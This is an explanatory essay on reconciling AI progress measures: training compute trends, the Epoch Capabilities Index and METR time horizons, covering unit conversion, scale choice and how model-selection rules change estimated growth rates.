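# Why measures of AI progress disagree, and how to reconcile them

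## What compute series and benchmark series measure, and how to compare their rates

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mainly with compute series and capability series. A compute series records how much computation developers use to train AI models over time, and a capability series records how well models do on tests over time. Computation is an input that developers buy, while test performance is an output that also depends on the data, the training methods and the skill of the people who built the model.

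Compute series and capability series often grow at different rates, and they sometimes support different conclusions about whether progress has accelerated. Some of this disagreement reflects a real difference between AI's inputs and its outputs. Much of it comes from differences in units, dates and the models included, and disappears once the figures are put on the same basis.

### The basic measures

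Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Estimates usually count only the final training run. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases on AI, estimates that xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. FLOP counts are simpler to interpret than measures of capability because they have a true zero, so a model with twice the count took twice the computation.

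A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a marking scheme, and it is informative only over a narrow range of ability. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% on a mock version of the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians. GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 87% on the mock AIME and 25% on the much harder FrontierMath. So by the time models began to score above zero on the mock AIME, GSM8K could measure almost no further improvement. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. A harder replacement cannot continue the old trend line because its scores are not comparable with the old ones, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) explains.

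One way to get around saturation is to combine many benchmarks into an index. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), made by Epoch AI, does this by estimating a single score for each model. The scale is arbitrary because Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. A score of 155 is therefore meaningful only when compared with another model's score, such as 150.

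Another way round is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, developed it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed human experts on a set of tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted this curve for each model:

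$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model succeeds, $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off with length. The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, an S-shape that turns any number into a probability. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and $p$ is 50%. (The ECI uses the same curve, with a model's capability where $\log h$ stands and a benchmark's difficulty where $\log t$ stands. This turns out to matter a good deal below.)

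A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds, on average, about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. People often misread the horizon as how long the model works, or as even odds on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts new measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten).

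### The headline rates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI also fitted a line through the reasoning models that exceeded every earlier model's ECI on release, and found a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering; OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini were the first. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the rate at about 15 points a year after April 2024. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled every 207 days. METR (2026) re-estimated that trend with a larger set of tasks and found shorter doubling times for later starting dates.

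| Series | Source | Period | Published rate | Factor a year | OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute (input) | Epoch AI | since 2020 | 5x a year | 5.0 | 0.70 |
| ECI frontier (output) | Epoch AI | since Sept 2024 | 14 points a year | none | none |
| ECI frontier (output) | Epoch AI | since April 2024 | about 15 points a year | none | none |
| 50% time horizon (output) | Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | doubles every 207 days | 3.4 | 0.53 |
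| 50% time horizon (output) | METR | since 2023 | doubles every 131 days | 6.9 | 0.84 |
| 50% time horizon (output) | METR | since 2024 | doubles every 89 days | 17 | 1.2 |

Compute that grows fivefold a year doubles every 157 days. Capability seems to be growing faster than compute by the 89-day figure, but slower by the 207-day figure. The rows also differ on acceleration. The compute row shows one steady rate since 2020, while the ECI frontier rose 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models.

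### Fitting a trend and converting its units

Most of these rates come from a log-linear fit. A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor each year, so its logarithm rises by the same amount each year and forms a straight line when plotted against the date. Kwa and colleagues fitted $\log(\text{horizon}) = a + b \times \text{release date}$ by ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total squared error. With natural logarithms and dates in years, the doubling time is $\ln 2 / b$, so their doubling time of 207 days corresponds to a $b$ of about 1.22 per year.

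Such a fit can be checked against its endpoints. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The horizon therefore grew by a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings, in a little over six years, which is one doubling roughly every 190 days. The regression gives a longer doubling time because it uses all the models, and o3 is above the fitted line.

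The same growth rate can appear as a yearly factor $g$, as OOM a year $r$, or as a doubling time $T$ in years:

$$r = \log_{10} g, \qquad T = \frac{0.301}{r}, \qquad g = 10^{\,r}$$

For compute, $g = 5$ gives $r = 0.70$ and $T = 0.43$ years, or 5.2 months. Epoch AI's 90% interval for $g$, 4x to 6x, corresponds to 0.60 to 0.78 OOM a year, or a doubling every 6.0 to 4.6 months. The dashboard also shows that compute among the top five models has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. That is four OOM, which would take 5.7 years at 0.70 OOM a year, so the two figures are roughly consistent.

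A percentage change in a doubling time can mislead, because a doubling time is the reciprocal of a rate. METR reports that its new task suite shortened the post-2023 doubling time from 165 days to 131 and describes this as 20% more rapid progress. The doubling time did fall by 21%, but the number of doublings a year rose by 26%, and the yearly growth factor rose by about 50%, from 4.6 to 6.9. Comparisons between series should use OOM a year (or doublings a year), since those add up over time, whereas doubling times and growth factors don't.

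### From ECI points to time horizons

The ECI rows of the table have no yearly factor because the index has no meaningful zero, so a rise from 130 to 143 is not a 10% improvement. Epoch AI provides a rough conversion from ECI points to time horizons. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points appeared to correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon. By that conversion, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days, and 15 points a year is three doublings, or one every 122 days.

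The converted figure is close to METR's own figure of 131 days for models since 2023, but this is much weaker evidence than a match between two independent measures, because the 5-point rate came from comparing ECI scores with METR's horizons. Suppose that the index rises $s$ points a year while the horizon doubles $d$ times a year. Comparing the two gives about $s/d$ points per doubling, and dividing $s$ by $s/d$ returns $d$. If METR's tasks overstate the growth in horizons, the points-per-doubling rate will be too low and the converted figure will repeat the overstatement. The comparison would reveal an arithmetic error, or a relationship that had broken down since launch, but it does not independently confirm METR's speed.

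The derivation behind the index lets one test how firm the number 5 is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated each model's capability $C$ from benchmark scores alone, without using task lengths. They then fitted a line from $C$ to the logarithm of METR's horizon on a random 60% or so of the models that had both, and checked it on the rest. The result was

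$$h = \exp(3.69\,C - 4.58)$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). One doubling therefore takes $0.693/3.69 = 0.188$ of their units. Their frontier rose 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67, which makes a doubling every 125 days and an interval from 102 to 152. (The main text of the paper says around five months and a footnote works it out as four; the footnote is right.)

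The two anchor models give the conversion from the original scale to ECI points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the original scale, and this gap of 0.84 units equals 20 points on the ECI. One unit is therefore about 24 ECI points, and a doubling is about 4.5 points, not 5. At 4.5 points per doubling, the 14 to 15 points a year correspond to a doubling every 110 to 117 days.

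The number of ECI points per doubling also changes when METR revises its tasks. In Epoch AI's table GPT-4 has an ECI of 126.2, so GPT-5 is 23.8 points above it. On METR's original task suite, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes to 138 between those two models, which is 4.7 doublings at 5.1 points each and matches the launch figure. On the suite that METR adopted in January 2026, the same models have horizons of 3.5 and 214 minutes, which is 5.9 doublings at 4.0 points each. This comparison uses only two models, GPT-4's ECI alone has a 90% interval from 121 to 130, and METR corrected a further mistake in its estimates that March. But the exchange rate clearly isn't constant, and the range for the converted doubling time is more like 97 to 130 days than 122 to 130.

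A fairer test would estimate the rate from older models and use it to predict newer ones. Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) both came out after the index launched, and they are 5.0 points apart. At the launch rate, that gap corresponds to one doubling, from the 293 minutes METR measured for Opus 4.5 to about 587 for Opus 4.6. METR measured 719 for Opus 4.6, which implies fewer points per doubling than the launch rate. However, METR's measurements are uncertain enough at that end of the scale that one pair of models is weak evidence.

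### Whether capability has a scale at all

Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals, in the way that one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. Without equal intervals, claims about speed and acceleration depend partly on the choice of axis. His first example is the pair of series above. The ECI frontier is a straight line, which suggests steady improvement, while METR's horizon in minutes curves steeply upwards, which suggests rapid acceleration. He says they are essentially the same picture with a transformed axis, because the logarithm of the horizon has the same place in METR's formula as capability has in the ECI's. A straight line in the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon.

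The choice of scale greatly affects which steps look big. In minutes, the move from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (293 to 719) is larger than the distance from zero to Opus 4.5. In ECI points, it is about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds the first reading absurd and thinks the logarithm is closer to what people mean by ability, partly because the time a human needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. He allows that one could take the opposite view and hold that time is what matters. When Epoch AI compared several capability series in April 2026, it first took the logarithm of METR's horizon because this makes the series approximately linear. That is a sensible convention, but the resulting straight line isn't evidence that progress is linear, since the scale was chosen to produce it.

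The ECI's intervals also come from an assumption. It uses a logistic curve to set how much capability separates a score of 50% from one of 88%. Using a different curve changes little, as Lewis concedes, but he doubts the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

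Epoch AI agrees in its FAQ that the absolute slope of the index is meaningless, but says that a change in slope still indicates faster or slower progress. This is correct for shifts and stretches of the scale, so the choice of anchor models can't create or remove an acceleration. For example, dividing every ECI score by 24 changes rates of 14 and 6 points a year to 0.58 and 0.25, but their ratio is still 2.3.

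The ratio of two growth rates on an index is unreliable when capability is not a linear function of the index. If "true" capability is $f(x)$, where $x$ is the index, then it grows at $f'(x)$ times the growth rate of the index. When $f$ is linear, $f'$ is constant and cancels out of the ratio, but otherwise the ratio gains an extra factor that depends on where on the scale each rate was measured. Epoch AI measured its two rates on almost separate parts of the scale, with non-reasoning records running from 126 to 138 and reasoning records from 137 to 162. The acceleration would disappear if a point in the upper range represented 43% as much improvement as a point in the lower range.

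Lewis gives a reason to expect a bend at that point. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong, and on average they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. METR's suite similarly joins a set of short tasks to a set of long ones. A shared distortion could therefore make both series turn upwards at about the same time, in which case their agreement would not be evidence of a real acceleration. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, since the same pattern would appear if the benchmarks had changed and the index had handled the change correctly. That seems right. There is a mechanism that could have caused a distortion, so the 2.3 shouldn't be treated as a clean measurement, but this falls well short of showing that the acceleration is false.

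The comparison also fails if the scale changes between the two readings. METR's estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 35% when the task suite changed, even though the model was the same. Slopes from the old and new suites are therefore on different scales, and their ratio reflects both AI progress and the change of suite.

Some comparisons stay the same under any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order. GPT-5 reached an ECI of 150.0 on 7 August 2025, and the first model from a Chinese developer to pass it in Epoch AI's table is Z.ai's GLM-5.1, on 7 April 2026. The lag is eight months whether capability is measured in points, in minutes, or on any other scale that ranks the models the same way, though it is still subject to measurement error. When people cannot agree on a scale, lags and the dates at which models pass a given level are usually the best things to compare.

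### An order for the checks

Someone reconciling two series should start with the explanations that are easiest to check, in this order: units, period, models, tasks and missing data. Real causes should come last, because an earlier check can remove or reverse the gap before anyone has spent effort explaining it. One example is the puzzle in the table, where compute grows 5x a year and the horizon doubles every 89 days.

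In the same units, compute grows by 0.70 OOM a year and the time horizon by 1.2, though a tenfold rise in FLOP is not equivalent to a tenfold rise in minutes. The compute rate starts in 2020, however, and the horizon rate in 2024. The closest match in METR's post is its full series from 2019, which doubles every 196 days, or 0.56 OOM a year. With the dates more closely matched, compute grows faster than the horizon, so the apparent lead of capability over compute came from the difference in starting dates.

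The next step is to check which models each series covers. The compute trend follows the top five models, while the ECI line follows models that set a record on the index, 13 of them in the reasoning era. METR's January 2026 re-estimate covers 14 models. A model can belong to one of these groups and not the others, so a clean comparison refits both series on a matched sample, the set of models, tasks and dates that they share. Tasks come after models because their effect is visible only when the set of models is held fixed. When METR changed its task suite, the post-2023 doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, although the set of models stayed mostly the same. That is a larger change than many of the accelerations people argue about.

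Missing data is harder to correct for because there is nothing to refit. Developers often don't disclose training compute. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and its tracker lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among those without a measurement. It also warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The gaps therefore fall at the recent, high end of both series, where a missing point can affect the slope most. Any difference that remains after these five checks may have a real cause, such as training methods that get more capability out of each FLOP, or computation that developers use outside the final training run.

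## Choosing which models count in a compute trend

Estimates of how fast training compute grows depend heavily on which models they include. Epoch AI's estimate of 5x a year covers only the largest language models since 2020. Other analyses, using overlapping data, have found rates from under 1.3x to more than 11x a year. Every such series has an inclusion rule, stated or not, that decides which models enter it. Changing that rule can change the estimated growth rate as much as a real change in the industry would.

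The best-documented disagreement is about how fast training compute grew between 2012 and 2022. One analysis found that it doubled every 3.4 months, another found a doubling every 5.7 months, and a third found less than one doubling in three years. Enough of the data is public to change one choice at a time and recalculate the trend after each change.

### The three analyses

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) covered 15 systems. The earliest was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the latest were AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained in 2017 to play board games. Compute grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, and the fitted line doubled every 3.4 months, or 1.06 OOM a year. The series included only results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough detail to estimate that compute. An appendix listed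 recent results that had needed only modest compute, but OpenAI left them out of the fit.

For most systems OpenAI counted the operations in the model's design and multiplied by the number of training passes. Where a paper gave too little detail for that, OpenAI multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually a third. The two methods agree closely for AlexNet, giving 4.7 × 10¹⁷ and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. OpenAI generally aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

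Three years later, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) extended OpenAI's chart with estimates for the largest experiments since, including OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and DeepMind's StarCraft II player AlphaStar. The compute of the largest run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times between 2015 and 2018. Later summaries describe this as a doubling time of more than two years, but Lyzhov's wording implies more than three years, or growth of less than 0.10 OOM a year.

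The replies to Lyzhov's post show how much a finding of this kind can depend on one model. Lyzhov put AlphaStar at 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP, which a reader corrected to 6 × 10²² because of a mix-up between chips and boards in the calculation. Another forum member had earlier estimated 2.4 × 10²⁴, forty times the corrected figure. That would have put AlphaStar roughly on OpenAI's trend line and left little slowdown to report in early 2019. Most of the difference came from an ambiguous sentence in DeepMind's announcement, which could mean that each of 600 agents trained for 14 days or that the whole group did. Lyzhov used the later journal article, which is the better source, so the slowdown probably wasn't an artefact.

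Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) used a much larger dataset, with over 120 systems going back to the 1950s. It estimated that training compute doubled every 5.7 months across the 93 systems between September 2012 and February 2022, or grew by 0.63 orders of magnitude a year.

### Refitting one step at a time

OpenAI's analysis and the 2022 analysis cover different models and different dates. An analyst can separate the effects of these differences by refitting the larger dataset over only the dates the smaller one covers. Any remaining gap between the two fits must come from the choice of models and the method of estimation. Restoring the full period then shows the effect of the dates.

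| Fit | Systems | Period | Doubling time (months) | OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | 2012 to 2017 | 3.4 | 1.06 |
| 2022 dataset, cut to OpenAI's dates | 31 | Sept 2012 to Dec 2017 | 3.7 | 0.98 |
| 2022 dataset, full period | 93 | Sept 2012 to Feb 2022 | 5.7 | 0.63 |

The gap is 0.43 orders of magnitude a year. Changing the models and method removes 0.09 of it, about 20%, and changing the period removes the other 0.34, about 80%. The shares would be 13% and 87% if calculated from doubling times in months, but doubling times are not additive.

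These shares are less precise than they look. The 95% interval for the middle row runs from 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes both 3.4 and 5.7, so the 20% share for models and method is indistinguishable from zero. Estimation error could also produce a share of about that size, since a threefold error at one end of a five-year series changes the growth rate between its endpoints by 0.09 OOM a year.

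The shares also depend on the order of the steps. Write $r(A, E)$ for the growth rate under OpenAI's rule $A$ in the early period $E$, and $r(B, L)$ for the rate under the 2022 rule $B$ in the long period $L$. The gap between them splits in two ways:

$$r(B,L) - r(A,E) = \big[r(B,E) - r(A,E)\big] + \big[r(B,L) - r(B,E)\big]$$

$$r(B,L) - r(A,E) = \big[r(A,L) - r(A,E)\big] + \big[r(B,L) - r(A,L)\big]$$

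The table follows the upper line, changing the models and then the dates. The lower line changes the dates first, which requires an estimate of $r(A, L)$, the rate that OpenAI's rule would give up to 2022. The rule's wording, "a lot of compute for their time", is too vague to reproduce exactly, but the endpoints allow a rough estimate. The largest system in the 2022 dataset, the language model Megatron-Turing NLG from October 2021, used about four times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero and about 1.2 million times as much as AlexNet. The increase from AlexNet is 6.1 OOM in nine years, or 0.67 OOM a year. When the dates are changed first, they account for about 90% of the gap and the models for about 10%.

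The order of the steps matters much more when the analyst also removes the models with exceptionally high compute. Removing the seven largest from the early period lengthens its doubling time from 3.7 months to 4.5, but removing the large models from the full period leaves its doubling time at 5.7 months. An analyst who removes them before extending the period will therefore attribute 40% of the original gap to them and 40% to the longer period, while one who extends the period first will attribute 80% to the longer period and none to the large models.

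This happens because the position of a point affects how much it tilts a fitted line. The large models are all at the end of the early period, so they make the line steeper. In the full period they are spread over the later half, and several lie near the middle of the period, where they have little effect on the slope. Neither order is the correct one. If a single figure is needed, averaging the two orders gives 20% for the large models and 60% for the period, but giving both sets of results and saying that the two choices interact is more informative.

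### One trend that slowed, or two trends

The 2022 analysis offers two readings of these results. Training compute may have followed a single trend that slowed after 2017, from doubling every 3.7 months to doubling every 4.5 months. Or a separate trend of very large models may have split off in late 2015, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Fan beat a professional Go player. On this second reading, the compute used to train ordinary models kept growing at about the same rate, doubling every 4.5 months until the end of 2017 and every 4.2 months afterwards. OpenAI's rate was so high because its series mixed early ordinary models with later, very large ones.

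The 2022 paper favors the two-trend reading for two reasons. First, a single trend with OpenAI's slope did not predict what happened after 2017, as Lyzhov had found. Second, from about 2016 companies were willing to spend far more on individual projects than earlier trends suggested. Rough estimates put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3 three years later.

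The slowdown still appears when the data are split. Training compute for the large models alone doubled every 3.0 months until December 2017, then every 8.7 months. Its growth fell from 1.2 orders of magnitude a year to 0.42, a steeper drop than in the combined series. The early rate comes from only seven models, but Lyzhov's claim was about the largest runs, and a weaker version of it is true whether the data are split or combined.

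The training compute of ordinary models doubled every 4.5 months in the earlier period and every 4.2 months in the later one, but every 5.7 months over the two together. The combined rate can be slower than both parts only if the level drops where they meet, in December 2017. The fitted line for the earlier period ends at about 10²⁰ FLOP, and the line for the later period starts at about 2 × 10¹⁹, five times lower. (With the large models included, the drop is twentyfold.) This is probably because the later sample contains more small systems, or because the short fits are too noisy to give reliable slopes, rather than because ordinary models suddenly became smaller. Time explains less than half of the variation in each fit. The similarity of 4.5 and 4.2 months is therefore weaker evidence for an unchanged trend than it appears.

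Much of the apparent disagreement about growth after 2017 arises because the rates describe different sets of models. From December 2017 to February 2022, compute grew by 0.80 OOM a year for all notable models and 0.42 for large ones, while Lyzhov found that the compute record grew by less than 0.10 a year over almost the same period. The difference in dates also matters, because no model exceeded AlphaGo Zero until August 2021, four months after Lyzhov's post. If the period runs from October 2017 to the release of Megatron-Turing NLG four years later, the record quadrupled, which is 0.15 OOM a year.

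Neither extreme predicted later growth well. GPT-3, released in May 2020, used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used 2 × 10²⁵, which implies growth of about 4.5x a year. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months, the largest model would have used nearly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by March 2023, 14 times the GPT-4 estimate. If it had doubled only once in those three years, the largest model would have used 6 × 10²³, over 30 times too low.

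### How a selection rule changes the slope

A series can consist entirely of unusually large models and still give the growth rate of ordinary ones. Suppose that the logarithm of compute for typical models rises by $b$ OOM a year, and that the models in a series average $k$ OOM above the typical model of the same date. Then

$$\text{measured growth} = b + \frac{dk}{dt}$$

If $k$ is constant, the line moves up but its slope stays the same. The measured rate is wrong for typical models only when $k$ changes, because the rule becomes stricter or looser over time.

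OpenAI's rule became stricter in practice. Between 2012 and 2014 most results used one to eight graphics chips, so a system could stand out with a fairly ordinary amount of compute. The series ended in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, and the results with modest compute that were left out of the fit were all recent. Epoch AI found that large-scale systems used two to three OOM more compute than other systems of the same year. A series that moved from typical models to such systems over five years would gain 0.4 to 0.6 OOM a year from selection alone. OpenAI's series made only part of that move, because its early systems were already somewhat large, but the full move would have an effect about as large as the entire gap between 1.06 and 0.63 OOM a year.

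The 2022 dataset had more explicit rules. A system had to include machine learning, report experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, which meant having over 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important improvement on earlier results, or deployment in a notable setting. Recent papers haven't had time to collect citations, so the authors used their own judgement for papers from 2020 onwards. This can make $k$ drift unintentionally, because a new model is easier to recognise as important if it used enormous compute.

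The authors then removed outliers with low compute. For each system they calculated

$$Z = \frac{\log C - \mu}{s}$$

where $C$ is its training compute, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\log C$ among systems published within about 18 months of it. They dropped systems with $Z$ below −2, which removed 5 of 123. Many of these came from new areas such as poker and the card game Hanabi. The rule was one-sided because the authors wanted to study models that pushed compute upwards. Even a few exclusions can matter. In an earlier version of the data, leaving in one or two unusually efficient models lengthened the doubling time from 6.2 months to about seven.

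For models after 2016, the authors used the same score to separate large-scale models, setting the threshold at $Z = 0.76$. They decided by eye which models looked large-scale and then picked a threshold that selected them, but this choice had little effect on the estimated doubling times. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 adds many borderline cases, raising the number of large-scale models from 20 to 32 and lengthening their doubling time from 10.3 months to 11.6 (from 0.35 to 0.31 OOM a year). That change is small next to the 95% interval for the original threshold, which runs from 7.6 to 21.9 months. The doubling time of the remaining models rises from 6.0 months to 6.7.

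This test shows that the exact position of the cut makes little difference, but it can't establish that there are two separate trends. Any scattered set of points has an upper group, and its slope can differ from the rest by chance. Evidence for a real split has to come from elsewhere, such as the change in spending.

### Record-setting models and the AlphaGo exclusions

The strictest kind of compute trend includes only record-setting models, those that used more compute than every earlier model. It's also the kind most easily distorted by a few outliers. AlphaGo Master, a Go-playing system from January 2017, used 22 times as much compute as any earlier model, and AlphaGo Zero used about twice as much as Master that October. In 2018, these two were at the end of the data and made growth look very fast. Once later models came out, the same two were near the start of the recent period and made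 growth look slow.

The 2022 analysis fitted the records from 2016 to 2022 with and without the two systems, but it reports the results inconsistently. In the text, the doubling time is one year (0.30 OOM a year) with them and roughly the same as in 2010 to 2015 without them. In the table of results, it is 8.5 months (0.42 OOM a year) with them and 7.5 months (0.48 OOM a year) without them. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The table is probably the safer source because it also gives sample sizes and intervals, although one interval has a misprint (its upper limit of 7.1 months is below the estimate of 7.5).

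In the table, excluding the AlphaGo systems improves the precision of the fit more than it changes the slope. With those systems included, the 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 19.3 months and the line explains 66% of the variation, compared with 93% when they are excluded.

Excluding the two systems also increases the number of records from seven to nine. AlphaGo Zero used so much training compute that several later models did not exceed it, and these become records once it is removed. After excluding a model from a record-setting series, the analyst therefore has to rebuild the list of records before refitting the trend. In a series that includes all models, the other points would stay the same. The 2022 paper advises against fitting trends to records in general, because a few expensive projects dominate them.

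Excluding the same two models still matters in a larger dataset with a less fragile rule for choosing models. In Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, which uses data up to May 2024, the training compute of the ten largest models at any time grew after 2018 by 4.2x a year without the AlphaGo systems (doubling every 5.8 months) and by 3.3x with them (every 7.0 months). Letting the fitted line change in level as well as slope at the 2018 break raises these estimates to 4.8x and 4.4x, so the shape of the line matters about as much as the exclusion.

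Epoch AI preferred to exclude the AlphaGo systems because they are untypical of modern machine learning. They play games, and most of their training compute was used to simulate games that generated training data. This reason concerns the systems themselves, so it is much better than excluding a point because it is far from the trend line. But it may not hold up well, because developers now train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. Much of that compute also goes to producing training data. A rule that excluded every system of this kind would exclude some of today's most capable models, so anyone who leaves out the AlphaGo systems should define the exclusion narrowly and publish results with and without them.

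### Epoch AI's later rules and the rates they give

After 2022, Epoch AI replaced the $Z = 0.76$ cut with a simpler definition of a frontier model, which is a model that was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. It also fitted separate trends for language models and for individual companies. The rates below come from its analysis of data up to May 2024, except the top-five rate, which comes from the dashboard.

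| Models included | Period | Factor a year | OOM a year | Question the rate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 | 0.61 | How fast does compute grow across influential AI work? |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 | 0.72 | How fast did the largest runs grow over the deep learning period? |
| Ten largest at release, without the AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 | 0.62 | How fast have the largest runs grown more recently? |
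| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 | 0.98 | How fast did language modelling as a field scale up? |
| Ten largest language models at release | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 | 0.70 | How fast do the largest language models grow? |
| Five largest language models at release | 2020 to 2026 | 5 | 0.70 | The same, with newer data |
| Largest models of one company | various starts to May 2024 | 4.9 to 7.1 | 0.69 to 0.85 | How fast does a single developer scale up? |

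The rates for all notable models and for the ten largest since 2010 come from the same database and period, but their 90% intervals (3.7x to 4.6x, and 4.9x to 5.7x) don't overlap. The difference is therefore mostly due to the rule for choosing models. With data only up to the release of GPT-3, the rates were further apart, at 3.2x and 6.9x. Epoch AI also applied its old $Z$ rule to the newer data and got 3.7x.

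A likely reason for the faster growth among the ten largest is that a rule with a fixed number of places becomes stricter as the field grows. An ordinary model can be among the ten largest when few notable models appear each year, but not when there are hundreds of candidates. In the notation above, $k$ rises. The $Z$ rule avoids this because it compares each model with others from around the same date. If this explanation is right, some of the 5.3x reflects growth in the number of models, and this effect should be smaller in series that start later.

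The number of places, by contrast, hardly affects the growth rate. Any number from 5 to 20 gave growth of between 5.2x and 5.4x a year for 2010 to 2024. A separate Epoch AI analysis of the largest models since 2018 found growth of 4.2x a year, and this changed little with 5, 10 or 15 places, or with a starting year between 2017 and 2019.

There is strong evidence that compute growth in the largest training runs slowed at some point between late 2016 and mid-2019. Fits that allow the trend to change beat a single straight line in every resampling of the data. Epoch AI notes that Lohn (2023) also found a slowdown after about 2017, using Epoch's data but including only models close to the previous record. Epoch tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the compute available, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. For all notable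 models, a single steady growth rate fits about as well as any alternative.

Language models show most clearly how the choice of models can change the apparent growth rate. They started far below the largest systems in other fields and caught up around 2020. Compute for notable language models grew by 9.5x a year from June 2017, with a 90% interval from 7.4x to 12.2x, but the ten largest grew by 5.0x a year once language models had caught up. Someone who looked only at language models could conclude that the 2018 trend had never ended, because OpenAI's old 3.4-month doubling time is 11.5x a year, which falls inside the 90% interval. The 9.5x rate accurately describes the field's expansion, but it would be badly wrong as a forecast for the largest runs, because the field can catch up only once.

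Growth rates for single companies aren't affected by changes in which companies are competing, but they rest on few data points. Compute for the largest models grew by 5.3x a year at OpenAI, 4.9x at Google DeepMind and 7.1x at Meta AI, and the 90% interval for OpenAI runs from 2.5x to 10.2x. Counting only OpenAI's five flagship GPT models roughly doubles its estimate to 10.9x, with an interval from 4.0x to 62.6x. That interval is too wide to be useful, even though the GPT series may seem the natural one to follow.

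AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* similarly points out that OpenAI's original series describes only the best-resourced projects. Those are the right projects to follow if progress depends on what the least constrained team can do. If progress depends more on the compute that a typical talented researcher can use, the trend in the largest runs is relatively uninformative. The rate for all notable models comes closer to measuring that researcher's compute, but it is still an imperfect guide because notable models are themselves a select group.

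The definition of a notable model has also changed. One version of Epoch AI's documentation requires over 5,000 citations, where the 2022 dataset required 1,000. It also admits a model on cost alone, if training cost over $1 million in 2023 prices or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far. Training cost rises with compute, so the cost rule adds models partly because they used a lot of compute. A series that combines the old and new rules could therefore show faster growth even if developers were building the same models. Epoch AI elsewhere estimates growth of 4.4x a year for notable models since 2010, slightly above its estimate of 4.1x for the period to May 2024. New models, revised estimates or the rule change could each explain the difference, and separating these explanations would require refitting the trend on a fixed list of models.

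Epoch AI's databases also label any model trained with over 10²³ FLOP as large-scale. This threshold is fixed, unlike the large-scale category of 2022, which compared models with their contemporaries. A fixed threshold works well for counting how many models have passed a given size, but poorly for estimating a growth rate. As the typical model's training compute rises towards the threshold, the models that pass it go from far above average to closer to average, so $k$ falls and the measured growth is too slow.

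The rate for the largest language models since 2020 is the most suitable of these for comparisons with recent language model benchmarks. It covers the right kind of model, and its estimates have stayed close together as data accumulated: 5.0x for mid-2020 to May 2024, 4.8x in a later Epoch AI analysis, and 5x in November 2026. The estimates agree partly because their samples share many models. Identifying the largest models also requires knowing how much compute models used, which developers often don't disclose.

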